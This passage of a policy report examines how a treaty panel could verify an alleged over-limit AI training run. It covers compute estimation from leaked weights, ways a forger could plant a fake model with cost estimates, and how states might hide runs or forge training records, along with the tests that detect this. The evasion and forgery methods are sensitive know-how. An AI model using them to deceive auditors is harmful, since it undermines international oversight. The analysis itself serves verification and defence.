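Training settings leave patterns in the weights. In *Classifying the Classifier*, Eilertsen and colleagues (2020) trained about 16,000 small image networks with varied settings, then trained other programs to recognise some of those settings from the weights alone. This approach needs thousands of models that resemble the suspect model and have known training settings, and nobody can train that many models with 200 billion weights. Nobody appears to have shown that any statistic of the weights reveals how many tokens a language model of that size was trained on.

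The obvious statistics, such as the typical size of the weights, are also probably poor measures of training compute. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, while updates from the data make the weights larger. The two effects eventually roughly balance. After that, the typical size of the weights depends mainly on the training settings, and training on another ten trillion tokens may hardly change it.

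The padding rows in the input vocabulary table are a possible exception. No text contains their tokens, so these rows shrink steadily if the program applies weight decay to them. With an average learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay setting of 0.1, a row loses 0.002 per cent of its size per step. It would keep about 0.7 per cent of its starting size after 250,000 steps and 0.005 per cent after 500,000, and the panel could easily tell these apart.

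Converting that into tokens requires the learning rate over time, the decay setting, the starting size and the number of tokens per step, none of which are in the file. Developers also vary the method. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with decay switched off for many of the weights and tied to the square of the learning rate for most of the others. The developers of Kimi K2 used their own optimizer. A forger can also set the padding rows to any size without affecting the model's answers. The idea might help to check a training record that the accused supplies, since the record would state the missing settings, but it would first need testing on models with known histories.

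### Capable models from small runs

Without a reliable way to recover D, an accuser may try to infer training compute from the leaked model's performance. This inference can fail, because a model that performs like models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used far less. Limite 1B, a model by Prignano and colleagues, has about one billion weights and scored 94 per cent on the 2026 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They put its training compute at 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP, between a tenth and a thousandth of what models with similar scores used. The MIRI draft would not require a report of a run that small.

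Distillation explains part of this. After the first stage of training, Limite learned from 5.5 million solutions, about 26 billion tokens in all, written by a teacher model with three billion weights. Writing each token takes one forward pass, which uses two operations per weight, so the solutions kept for training took about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write. The true figure is higher, because the team discarded most of the solutions that reached a wrong answer. Training the teacher took additional compute, and none of this shows in Limite's size.

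Limite's ability is narrow, however. Prignano and colleagues warn that outside mathematics it may misread a request or replace it with a mathematical problem. A panel should therefore test a leaked model on many unrelated subjects, because a high score in one field takes little training compute and broad ability takes much more.

Better data has a similar effect. DatologyAI, which sells data selection, trained a 3-billion-weight model with 1.8 × 10²² FLOP that outperformed a Liquid AI model trained with about ten times as much compute. The tests covered general knowledge and reading in English and 13 other languages. But DatologyAI's model was also larger and had a more efficient balance of size and data. With its original constants, the loss formula predicts a loss only 0.02 higher for DatologyAI's model than for Liquid AI's, so better data had to close a much smaller gap than the tenfold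 difference in compute suggests. An investigator who ranked the two models' training compute by their test scores would still get the order wrong.

Methods also improve from year to year. Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of compute as K2's did. If the company's figure is roughly right, a panel that calibrated its estimate on K2 would overstate K3's compute by the same factor. The panel can see the new layers in the file and allow for them to some extent, but it cannot see changes to the data or the optimizer.

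Pruning causes errors in the opposite direction. A developer can train a large model, remove some of its layers and units, and then train the rest a little more to repair the damage. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Someone who found only a pruned version with 3 billion weights and applied the rule to the same number of tokens would estimate 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The comparison tests for descent can expose the pruning if the larger model is available, but a secret project could delete it.

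Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to estimate. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training favours whatever led to the better ones. Generating the attempts may take most of the computation, but the weights file doesn't record how many there were. Prignano and colleagues discarded every group of attempts in which the model always succeeded or always failed. Such groups contribute nothing to the update, so they leave no trace in the weights even in principle. For the last of three rounds, they also trained a second model to judge how promising a partial solution was, and its weights are separate from those of the model that answers questions.

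Moonshot, K3's developer, did this on a far larger scale. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it trained nine specialised models, distilled them into one, and created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated practice environments) during reinforcement learning and evaluation. If the model wrote 20,000 tokens in each sandbox, generating the text alone took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If it wrote 200,000, that rises to about 2 × 10²⁴. Neither token count comes from Moonshot, and K3's weights don't show which is closer.

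### Files that look larger than their training

A developer or a forger can also make a model bigger without training it for long, for example by upcycling it. Suppose a model with 14 billion weights was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its new owner makes eight copies of the layers that hold 10 billion of those weights, and each copy serves as an expert. The new model has 84 billion weights, of which 24 billion are active if two experts process each token. The owner then trains it on another trillion tokens.

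The original training took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the new training 1.4 × 10²³, for a total of 9.8 × 10²³. An investigator who knew that the model was trained on 11 trillion tokens, but didn't notice the copying, would apply the rule of six FLOP per active weight per token to all 11 trillion. With 24 billion active weights, that gives 1.6 × 10²⁴. The actual total is just inside the MIRI draft's limit for a run, while the investigator's estimate is well outside it. (If the small model predated the agreement, the new training would separately exceed the draft's limit on post-training.) The panel should therefore compare the model's experts with each other before applying the rule, because copies that have had little further training remain very similar.

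A forger who wants to suggest a huge run can add experts that the model never uses, which enlarges the file without changing the answers. The panel can detect them by running varied text through the model and counting how often it uses each expert. Developers try to spread the work evenly across experts, as K3's did with a new balancing method, so an unused expert would stand out.

Duplicating the experts that the model uses is a better disguise. If K3 had two copies of every expert and used 32 at a time instead of 16, with each copy contributing half as much, its outputs would be the same, but its active parameter count would rise from 104 billion to about 153 billion. Every expert would appear to be in use, so the panel would again have to look for duplicates.

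### Which computation the rule counts

Kimi K2.5 is almost exactly the same size as K2, with about 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. The reference page *Kimi K2.5* describes K2 as the model's backbone. AgentWiki, a less authoritative source, reports that Moonshot trained K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. If those came on top of K2's 15.5 trillion, the new training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the two stages together took about 5.9 × 10²⁴. K2.5 would then break a limit of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP only if K2's training counted towards the total.

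Text generated by other models raises the same question. In an invented example, a laboratory takes a public model with 100 billion active weights, already trained on 10 trillion tokens, and trains it on 6 trillion more. A teacher model with 400 billion active weights generates 1 trillion of the new tokens. The public model's original training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the new training takes 3.6 × 10²⁴, and generating the teacher's text takes 8 × 10²³.

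| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Over a limit of 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| New training only | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| New training and synthetic text | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| New and inherited training | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| All three | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The weights are identical in all four rows. The answer changes again under the MIRI draft, because if the public model predated the agreement, all the new training counts as post-training and is 36 times the limit of 10²³.

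The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, though it imposes duties on developers and does not ban large runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's introductory text, includes compute spent on methods intended to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The teacher's 8 × 10²³ FLOP would therefore normally count. The word "cumulative" also suggests counting the compute the laboratory inherited, in which case the model crosses the threshold.

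The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines have a separate test for who is responsible for a modified model. As a rule of thumb, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. In the invented case, the modification used 60 per cent, so the laboratory would be responsible. If a treaty had no such test, states could argue about whether the offence was committed by the state that trained the public model or the one that continued training it.

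Whether K3's total reaches 10²⁵ FLOP could depend entirely on the counting rule. If its first stage used as many tokens as K2's, that stage took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving only about 3 × 10²³ below the threshold. Nine specialised models and tens of millions of practice sessions could easily use that much if the rule counts them. Sandboxes used only for evaluation would probably not count, but only Moonshot's records could identify them.

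The computation used for experiments is also hard to estimate from the weights. *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) quotes Yang Zhilin, the company's chief executive, as saying that the training cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments". A limit on individual runs, such as the MIRI draft's, would exclude most of that work unless a single experiment exceeded it. A limit on a project's total computation would include it, but the finished weights don't contain the test runs and abandoned versions, so a panel enforcing that limit would have to count the computation from the laboratory's logs.

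## What it would take a third party to make a convincing planted model

A panel can estimate training compute only roughly, so a forger does not need a model trained with the alleged amount. The file must still pass the panel's other tests, and the forger's costs rise steeply as those tests become harder to pass. A forger could rename a public model in an afternoon, tune one to sound like the accused's model, restructure one to hide its origin, distil the accused's public model into a new network, or train a large model from scratch, which can cost more than a billion dollars.

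### Relabelling a public model

Anyone who can download a large file can rename a public model and present it as the state's. The panel will find out quickly, because comparing the weights with those of public models takes minutes and still works if the forger has changed the number format. But a forger who mainly wants to damage the state's reputation may not care what a panel concludes two months later.

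The public models of late 2026 are good enough to make such a fake believable at first. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Kimi K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in benchmarks that Moonshot published, but trailed Claude Fable 5. A panel that estimated the training compute of a renamed K3 would correctly conclude that it far exceeded the MIRI draft's limit. Only the comparison with public models would show that the weights were already public and that someone else had made them.

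Many people would recognise K3 by its unusual size, but a forger could choose a less famous model. In July 2026 Upstage, the Korean company in the GLM dispute, released Solar Open 2, which has 250 billion weights and would fill about 500 gigabytes at two bytes each. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares it with open models from four other companies, which have 128 to 310 billion weights. All five scored between 79 and 86 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, in Upstage's tests. A file of roughly the scenario's size that performs well on exams is therefore not unusual.

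The cheap methods work better against some states than others. Leading Chinese developers publish their weights, while American laboratories generally keep their most capable models private. A forger who wants to implicate China can start from a strong Chinese model. To implicate the United States, the forger would have to use one of the weaker models that American companies have released, or retrain a foreign one.

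An agreement would gradually make relabelling harder. Once members stopped training above the limit, only states outside the agreement would add to the public models above it. The panel could collect nearly all of these models before anybody made an accusation.

### Tuning a public model to sound like the accused's

Earlier experiments showed that light tuning can change a model's name, style and political answers, and it takes little compute. Tuning a model the size of Solar Open 2, which has 15 billion active weights, on a billion tokens takes 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 would need 63 hours to do this at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic.

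Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised price of an H100 in November 2026 at $3.92 an hour. Even if the forger's software ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the bill would be about $2,500, or $17,000 for a model with as many active weights as K3. The forger would also need sample responses from the accused's chatbot, and 100,000 of them might cost another $13,000. A small team with ordinary experience of fine-tuning could finish in a few weeks. The forger would not have to report the training under the MIRI draft, because it would use far less than 10²² FLOP.

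A tuned model is more persuasive to journalists than a renamed one, but a panel is almost as likely to detect that it was derived from another model. The panel can use the independence tests to identify derived models even after hundreds of times as much further training as the tuning involves.

### Restructuring a public model to hide its descent

Reordering a model's hidden units takes almost no effort, but it does not defeat the activation test of Zhu and colleagues. Pruning the model does not reliably hide its origin either. They matched the blocks of two Sheared Llama models, which other researchers had pruned from 7 billion weights to 1.3 and 2.7 billion, to blocks in the original. Where Meta had narrowed a layer from 14,336 units to 8,192, the test could also indicate which units had probably survived.

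None of those experiments went as far as rebuilding every layer, which a forger could try. The rebuilt model would need a good deal of training to recover its abilities, but nobody appears to have measured how much. If a model with 15 billion active weights needed a trillion tokens, the repair would take 9 × 10²² FLOP. On reserved H100s, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rented at Sarı's median price of $3.26 an hour, that would cost about $200,000. Paying a few experienced researchers for some months would probably cost more, since they would have to run the published tests on each version and try again whenever a test detected the original.

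A forger who restructured a public model as heavily as Upstage did to make Solar Open 2 would still have to pay for something close to a complete training run. Upstage copied 5.69 billion of Solar Open 2's weights, or 2.3 per cent, from the earlier Solar Open, including the token tables and parts of the attention layers. It gave the rest random starting values and trained the model on about 12 trillion tokens. In a trial on a slightly smaller model, copying those weights cut the training needed to reach a certain loss from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. The saving of 8.9 billion tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of the full run, although the advantage was still growing at that point in the trial.

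The two Solar models would also make a useful control pair, because both sets of weights are public and the report lists which tables Upstage copied. A panel could check whether its tests still detect the inherited 2.3 per cent after 12 trillion tokens of training. If the tests do, a forger would have little chance of hiding the origin of a model that inherited more from its parent.

### Distilling the accused's model into a fresh network

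A network trained from random weights on the output of the accused's public model has no parent model for the weight tests to find. Training on large amounts of machine-written text is now ordinary practice. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report*, Upstage used its own Solar Pro 2 and other open models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens for the first Solar Open. For Solar Open 2, 60 per cent of the main data mixture was synthetic.

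Suppose a forger trains a student with 12 billion active weights on 4.5 trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 15 billion. Generating the text takes 1.35 × 10²³ FLOP, and training on it takes 3.24 × 10²³. The total is about 320,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed above, or $1 million at the reserved price. With a teacher of K3's size, the cost rises to about $2.9 million. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training on it, so the actual cost would be higher. The forger would also need a team that can train a large model, and the work would probably take several months.

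If the teacher's weights are public, the student can learn from the teacher's probability for every possible next token, as well as from its text. Upstage used this method to merge twelve specialised models into Solar Open 2. If the weights are private, the forger has to collect the teacher's answers, and doing so through false accounts might leave evidence in the accused's records. But Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with closed American models. These purchases are much harder to detect because the original users were legitimate customers.

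Measuring the student's ability is a more promising test than identifying its teacher, which would only help the forger. A student is usually somewhat weaker than its teacher on a broad range of subjects, so the accuser would have to explain why a secret model from an enormous training run is weaker than one the accused offers to the public.

### The price of training from scratch

A forger needs 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours, to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million. Both the speed and the price are optimistic for late 2026.

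Prices depend on the type of contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October and the median advertised price at $3.53. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* gives a September rent in east China of 87,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on an annual contract. If the server holds the usual eight chips, that is a little over $2 per chip-hour. So $2 is possible, but a forger would be unlikely to get that price for thousands of chips at short notice.

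Upstage's engineers recorded how fast they could train the first Solar Open, which has 12 billion active weights. Training started at 3,200 tokens a second on H200 chips and eventually reached 7,200 on the newer B200. These figures must be per chip, because otherwise the run could not have finished within the planned three months. They correspond to 2.3 × 10¹⁴ and 5.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip.

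| Chip and hourly price | Useful operations per second | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | $1.4 million | $14 million | $139 million |
| H100 at $3.26 (reserved) | 4 × 10¹⁴ | $2.3 million | $23 million | $226 million |
| H200 at $4.61 (on demand) | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | $5.6 million | $56 million | $556 million |
| B200 at $7.99 (on demand) | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | $4.3 million | $43 million | $428 million |
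| B200 at $7.99, at Solar Open 2's overall rate | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | $15 million | $148 million | $1.5 billion |

The last row comes from a disclosed run. Upstage's model page, *Solar Open 2*, lists 15 billion active weights, about 12 trillion tokens and 2 million B200 hours. By the usual rule, the training took 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged only 1.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The simple method, with H100s at $2 an hour, would have priced the run at $1.5 million, but 2 million B200 hours cost $16 million at the current on-demand price.

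Upstage does not explain what the 2 million hours include. If the first stage of training had run as fast as its predecessor's, it would have needed about 580,000 hours, leaving 1.4 million for other work such as training the twelve specialised models. The new design may also have run more slowly. Upstage took part in a government programme that supports companies with chips, so its own bill may have been quite different. For a forger's budget, though, the higher figure is probably the better guide, because a model that only predicts text would not pass for a finished product. (If the supposed leak is an early checkpoint, the forger can skip the later stages.)

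A forger with enough money may still be unable to get the chips. To finish within 90 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a forger would need about 320 chips for 10²⁴ FLOP, 3,200 for 10²⁵ and 32,000 for 10²⁶. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip market, describes high prices and almost no available clusters early in the year. The firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that the rental price of NVIDIA's newest generation, which includes the B200, had doubled since February. In September a Chinese customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for three months, 18 per cent above the top of the usual range, and found no supplier.

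The cost also depends on engineering skill. The first Solar Open ran at 4,000 tokens a second on the B200 before the engineers improved their software, partly by fixing a number-format error that slowed every step. At the original speed, the same training would have cost 80 per cent more. Upstage relied on one partner to build and operate its clusters and another to assemble training data. A forger who needs similar help has to trust more people to keep quiet.

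### How the legal limit decides who can forge

The lower the limit, the more parties can afford to train a model that actually exceeds it. Both Solar models exceeded the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Upstage planned the first one for 480 chips. A run of that size costs $1.4 million to $15 million, which a medium-sized company, a wealthy individual or almost any intelligence service could pay. Many states could also afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but most private groups could not. Exceeding a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which two of the proposals set, would cost at least $1.4 billion, and only some governments and the largest companies could spend that much on a deception.

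These are today's open-market prices, and a working agreement would change them. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft allows outside a declared facility would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a forger bound by the agreement would have to find unregistered chips or deceive the inspectors. The most likely forger is therefore a state that has an undeclared cluster or never joined the agreement.

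A member state that trained an over-limit model to frame a rival would commit the same violation it alleges, and a thorough investigation might expose this. That risk should deter some members, but not a state outside the agreement.

A forger can also fake a violation without committing one, by training a model with less compute than the limit. A model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP costs half as much as one trained with 10²⁴, and the panel may be unable to rule out that it used five or ten times more. The model's performance would not settle the question, because scores can rise without more compute in the first stage of training. Between January and July 2026, Upstage's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 66 to 86 per cent, although the first stage took less compute for the new model (about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP) than for the old one (1.4 × 10²⁴). The new model's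 later training was much more extensive, but a forger's might be too. A low limit therefore makes it cheap to commit a real violation and blame it on a state, and raising the limit slightly would not stop a forger from faking one with a smaller run.

### What stays difficult

Even a well-funded forger could make a planted model match the accused's unreleased models only by stealing their weights. An authentic leak may well match one of those models, because developers often reuse their own weights, as Upstage did. A match would therefore be evidence that the leak is authentic. The lack of a match would be weaker evidence that the leak was planted, because the accused could also have trained the leaked model from random starting weights.

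Intermediate checkpoints are hard to fake for a different reason. Somebody who tuned or restructured a public model has no record of its early training and would have to invent one. Somebody who trained from scratch has real checkpoints and logs, but these come from the forger's cluster and have to match the data centre named in the accusation. A panel could check the match with figures like those for the first Solar Open, where 480 chips at 7,200 tokens a second each would take 66 days to process 19.7 trillion tokens. A log that put the same run at 30 days would conflict with those figures, and so would a data centre that held only 200 such chips. The forger therefore needs to know which chips the accused had, how many, and when they were free.

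Authentic records can also contain irregularities. Solar Open 2's average scores fell slightly during the last stage of its initial training, and Upstage then merged four checkpoints to make the version it kept. An investigator who did not know about the merge might find it suspicious that no single step in the training log produced those weights.

To imitate real training on the accused state's private documents, a forger would also need a large stolen archive of them, which few besides an intelligence service would have.

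The account of the leak may be the hardest part to invent, because the panel can keep asking questions. A thief could copy a 400-gigabyte file over a connection of 100 megabits a second in nearly nine hours, or carry it out on an ordinary portable drive. A real employee should be able to say which they did, when they had access, what else was in the directory and which earlier runs had failed. The panel can compare the answers with employment records, network logs and the dates in the file. A forger can avoid these questions by using an unsigned note, as in the scenario, but that gives the panel very little to rely on. A forger that has recruited a real employee of the accused state's laboratory could answer most of the questions truthfully, which is one more reason to regard a hostile intelligence service as the most dangerous forger.

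For a model trained from scratch, outside inquiries are also the panel's best chance of finding the real maker, because renting thousands of chips leaves contracts and payment records, and the people who ran the chips can talk.

| Method, cost and time | Comparison with public weights | Tests of name, style and teacher | Compute estimate | Checkpoints and logs | Inquiries outside the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
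| Relabelling: almost free, hours | Exposes it | Often raise doubts, because the old name and habits remain | Supports the accusation if the public model is large enough | The forger has none from the original run | Rarely needed |
| Tuning: under $50,000, weeks | Exposes it | Can mislead the panel | Supports the accusation if the public model is large enough | Cover only the short final stage | May find purchases of chatbot output |
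| Restructuring: perhaps $200,000 plus staff, months | Probably exposes it if the test resists disguise, but nobody has tried a full rebuild | Can mislead the panel if the forger also tunes the model | May be wrong in either direction | Start from a model that already works, unless forged | May find rented chips or staff |
| Distilling: $1 million to $3 million or more, months | Finds no parent | Correctly identify the accused's public model, which helps the forger | Too rough to show that the run was smaller than alleged | Authentic, but fit the forger's cluster and data | May find bulk purchases of chatbot output or rented chips |
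| Training from scratch: $1.4 million to $15 million for 10²⁴ FLOP and ten times as much for 10²⁵, several months | Finds no parent | Weak evidence, which tuning can change | Correctly finds a large run | Authentic, but fit the forger's cluster and dates | Best chance of exposing it |

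## What the accused state can show in its defence

The accused state in the scenario says it has never seen the file. If that is true, it has to prove that something did not happen. Complete and accurate records of every training run it has declared would not prove this, because the panel would receive the same records whether or not the state had also carried out a secret run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes a similar point about companies, noting that a company cannot prove it trained no other models by publishing hashed records of its large runs.

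A state can get round this difficulty by showing where the file really came from, or by accounting for every chip that could have done the training. Showing the origin is a much better defence, because the panel can check it without searching a whole country for a hidden run.

### Tracing the file to a public model

The state's best reply is to name the public model that the forger used to make the file. The panel doesn't have to trust the state, because any laboratory can download that model and repeat the independence tests. If the forger reordered the hidden units to disguise the file's origin, the state can also publish the reordering that reverses the change, so that anyone can apply it and check whether the weights line up position by position.

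The panel has to confirm that the model was public before the leak. Otherwise, a guilty state could fine-tune its own leaked model, upload the result under a stranger's name and then claim to have found it. Copies downloaded before the leak by people with no connection to the state would rule this out.

Even if the leaked weights came from a public model, the accused state could still have trained that model beyond the limit on post-training. A long additional run is unlikely, though, if the leaked weights differ only slightly from the public ones.

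### Letting the panel test the state's own models

If no public model matches, the state can offer its private models for comparison. Shavit suggests a "trusted cluster" for such sensitive checks, with chips that both sides trust and no outside connection. The state would load its weights there, the panel would run an agreed test, and only the result would leave.

Rival states may never agree on which chips to trust. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own computer. Both computers receive the same data and run the same test, and a result leaves the room only if both produce it.

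Once the panel has ruled out a common public ancestor, a match with a private model means that either the accused state or a thief made the leaked file. This would badly damage the defence of a state that could not point to a lawful training run. A state that suspects an older model was stolen should therefore produce that model's training records at the same time.

If nothing matches, the panel learns only that the file does not descend from the models it could test, and a guilty state would leave out the model it did descend from. The panel can check some of what it receives by asking the state's public chatbots questions and comparing their answers with those of the supplied weights. It cannot check unreleased models this way, so it would need a dated list of them, or laboratory records and staff who can say what else existed. Even a complete set of the state's other models would not rule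 out a secret one trained from scratch.

The state may refuse to show its models at all. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which a refusal to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. The comparison is fair if the state agreed to such inspections beforehand. Without that agreement, treating refusal as a sign of guilt would let anyone with an anonymous file force a rival to open its laboratories.

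### Opening the records of a permitted run

Under explanation D, the file is the state's own lawful or older model. The state can admit this and produce the training records. Its case is strongest if the leaked file is identical to a checkpoint from a declared run, or is plainly a compressed copy of one. The panel must then check whether the records are true and, above all, whether they leave out part of the training.

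Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all its developers together. Checkers therefore repeat only samples of the run, as in the proof-of-learning scheme that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model. The trainer keeps checkpoints, along with the settings and exact data used between them, so that the checker can repeat any segment and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

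The comparison has to allow for rounding differences between chips. In a version of the test that Choi and colleagues use, the checker calculates

error = ‖Ŵ − W₂‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)

where W₁ and W₂ are the recorded weights at the start and end of the segment, Ŵ is the result of the repetition, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. Suppose the recorded segment moved the weights by 10.08 units, the repetition moved them by 10.12, and the two end points are 0.1 apart. The error is 0.1/10.1, or about 1 per cent. The panel can set its tolerance by repeating a few segments several times and seeing how much the results vary.

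If 5 per cent of the segments are false, a panel that repeats 60 chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment. If only one in a thousand is false, the chance falls to 6 per cent.

Proof-of-learning assumes that a forger will use less computation than the original run took, since otherwise the forger might as well train a model honestly. A state hiding a violation might be willing to use more, and it also knows the model's true history. Choi and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, proof-of-training-data, under which the records must withstand any computationally feasible forgery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the panel could relax this standard if it had an account of the state's chips, because the state could then use no more computation on a forgery than the declared work would have taken.

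### Hiding most of a run

A state that used five times the permitted computation has to leave four-fifths of it out of its records. The crudest way is to present nearly finished weights as the random starting values. Shavit describes a variant that is particularly useful for evading a compute limit, in which the state reports one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. An agreement can prevent both by requiring developers to draw the starting values from a public random-number generator with a short seed. The panel can then regenerate the values and compare them with the reported ones.

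A state could also report the beginning and end of a run and leave out the middle. Only the segment that bridges the gap would be false, so a verifier who checks segments at random would probably miss it. But the weights would have to move an unusually long way in that segment. Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 training runs like this, and the jump was obvious. A more careful forger can invent checkpoints along a straight line across the gap, which splits the large jump into several small ones.

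Choi and colleagues use the order of the training data to catch invented checkpoints. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage gradually fades. Choi and colleagues measure the advantage as the average loss on unseen texts minus the loss on the text in question. Suppose the average loss on unseen texts stays at 3.00, while the loss on one training text falls from 2.98 at one checkpoint to 2.90 at the next. The advantage has risen from 0.02 to 0.10, so the model probably trained on that text between the two checkpoints. In a genuine record, the advantage for each batch of data is greatest at the checkpoint saved immediately after the model trained on that batch. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern because no training produced them.

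They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on published Pythia models with up to a billion. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. Checking 1 per cent of the data added about 1.3 per cent to the cost of the run. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the prices in the previous section, that would be roughly $18,000 to $200,000.

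The test cannot find data that the state has left out of the records, because the panel doesn't know which texts to try. Repeating a segment of the training can reveal such data. In trials, it exposed a segment with 50 per cent more text of the same kind, and one with only 5 per cent more of a different kind. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. This weakness matters if the agreement bans certain data. It would help a state much less in hiding four-fifths of the computation, since nearly every segment would then fail.

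Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. The model generates its own training data, so a developer cannot fix the data's order in advance, and neither Choi and colleagues nor *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) considers the method applicable. A state could have accurate records of the first stage of training and still be unable to prove how much computation it used afterwards.

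The order of the data may also help to link the records to the leaked file. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites work by Kuditipudi and colleagues, among others, as evidence that language models learn the rough order of their training data. If the leaked model did, it should predict texts from late in the recorded run slightly better than comparable texts from early in it. The panel could compare the strength of this trend in the recorded order with its strength when the order is shuffled. This test might still work on a copy altered so much that it no longer matched any checkpoint.

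### Can different data account for the same weights?

Even a record that passes these checks might list the wrong data. In each training step, the program averages the corrections from a batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) used this to forge training records in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They kept the real checkpoints and replaced each batch that contained unwanted examples. To choose each replacement, they drew many batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose step ended closest to the next checkpoint. They concluded that nobody can formally prove from a training record that particular data was absent.

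The main danger for a treaty panel is that a state could claim a new model predates the agreement and replace every recent text in the training records with an older one. This forgery is less useful against a charge of excessive computation, because the false record has as many training steps as the true one.

Thudi and colleagues proved that forging becomes possible, to any desired precision, as batches grow without limit, and they obtained small errors in practice. But they did not check whether those errors were as small as rounding errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues later disputed how easy forging is. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), they measured both types of error on several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind current language models. The errors from forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger than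 the rounding errors. A panel that sets its tolerance no higher than the rounding error would therefore catch the published attacks.

Suliman and colleagues also discuss a stricter proposal by Baluta and colleagues, who would accept no error. Baluta and colleagues proved that the existing attacks cannot meet that standard. A panel could apply the standard only with the original hardware and software, which the accused might have since replaced.

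None of this proves that a better attack is impossible. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid data to reproduce a step exactly may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives mathematical support for the view that data that could forge a single step is rare. It leaves open whether a forger could let the weights drift in one step and correct them in a later one. The panel should therefore treat a successful check as good evidence about the data, but not proof, and should look for independent evidence of the date.

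### Accounting for every large cluster

If the state never trained the model and cannot say who did, it can try to show that all its chips were doing something else. This is the only reply that directly addresses the possibility of a secret run, but it is the weakest in practice because a few hundred overlooked chips may be enough for such a run.

According to Shavit, a full account would require governments to track each AI chip from the factory to its owner. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would save a hash of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the owner for training records that show how it produced those weights. A secret run would leave hashes that the owner could not explain without admitting to it.

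The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run.

| Limit to enforce (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year if the state has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if it has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

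In the second row, 314 chips in 100,000 take part in the run, and each has about a 95 per cent chance of having saved a hash in a given month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being incriminating, and a sample of 771 chips has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that is. Only hashes saved after the run has passed the limit count as evidence, so the estimates are for runs that reach at least twice the limit.

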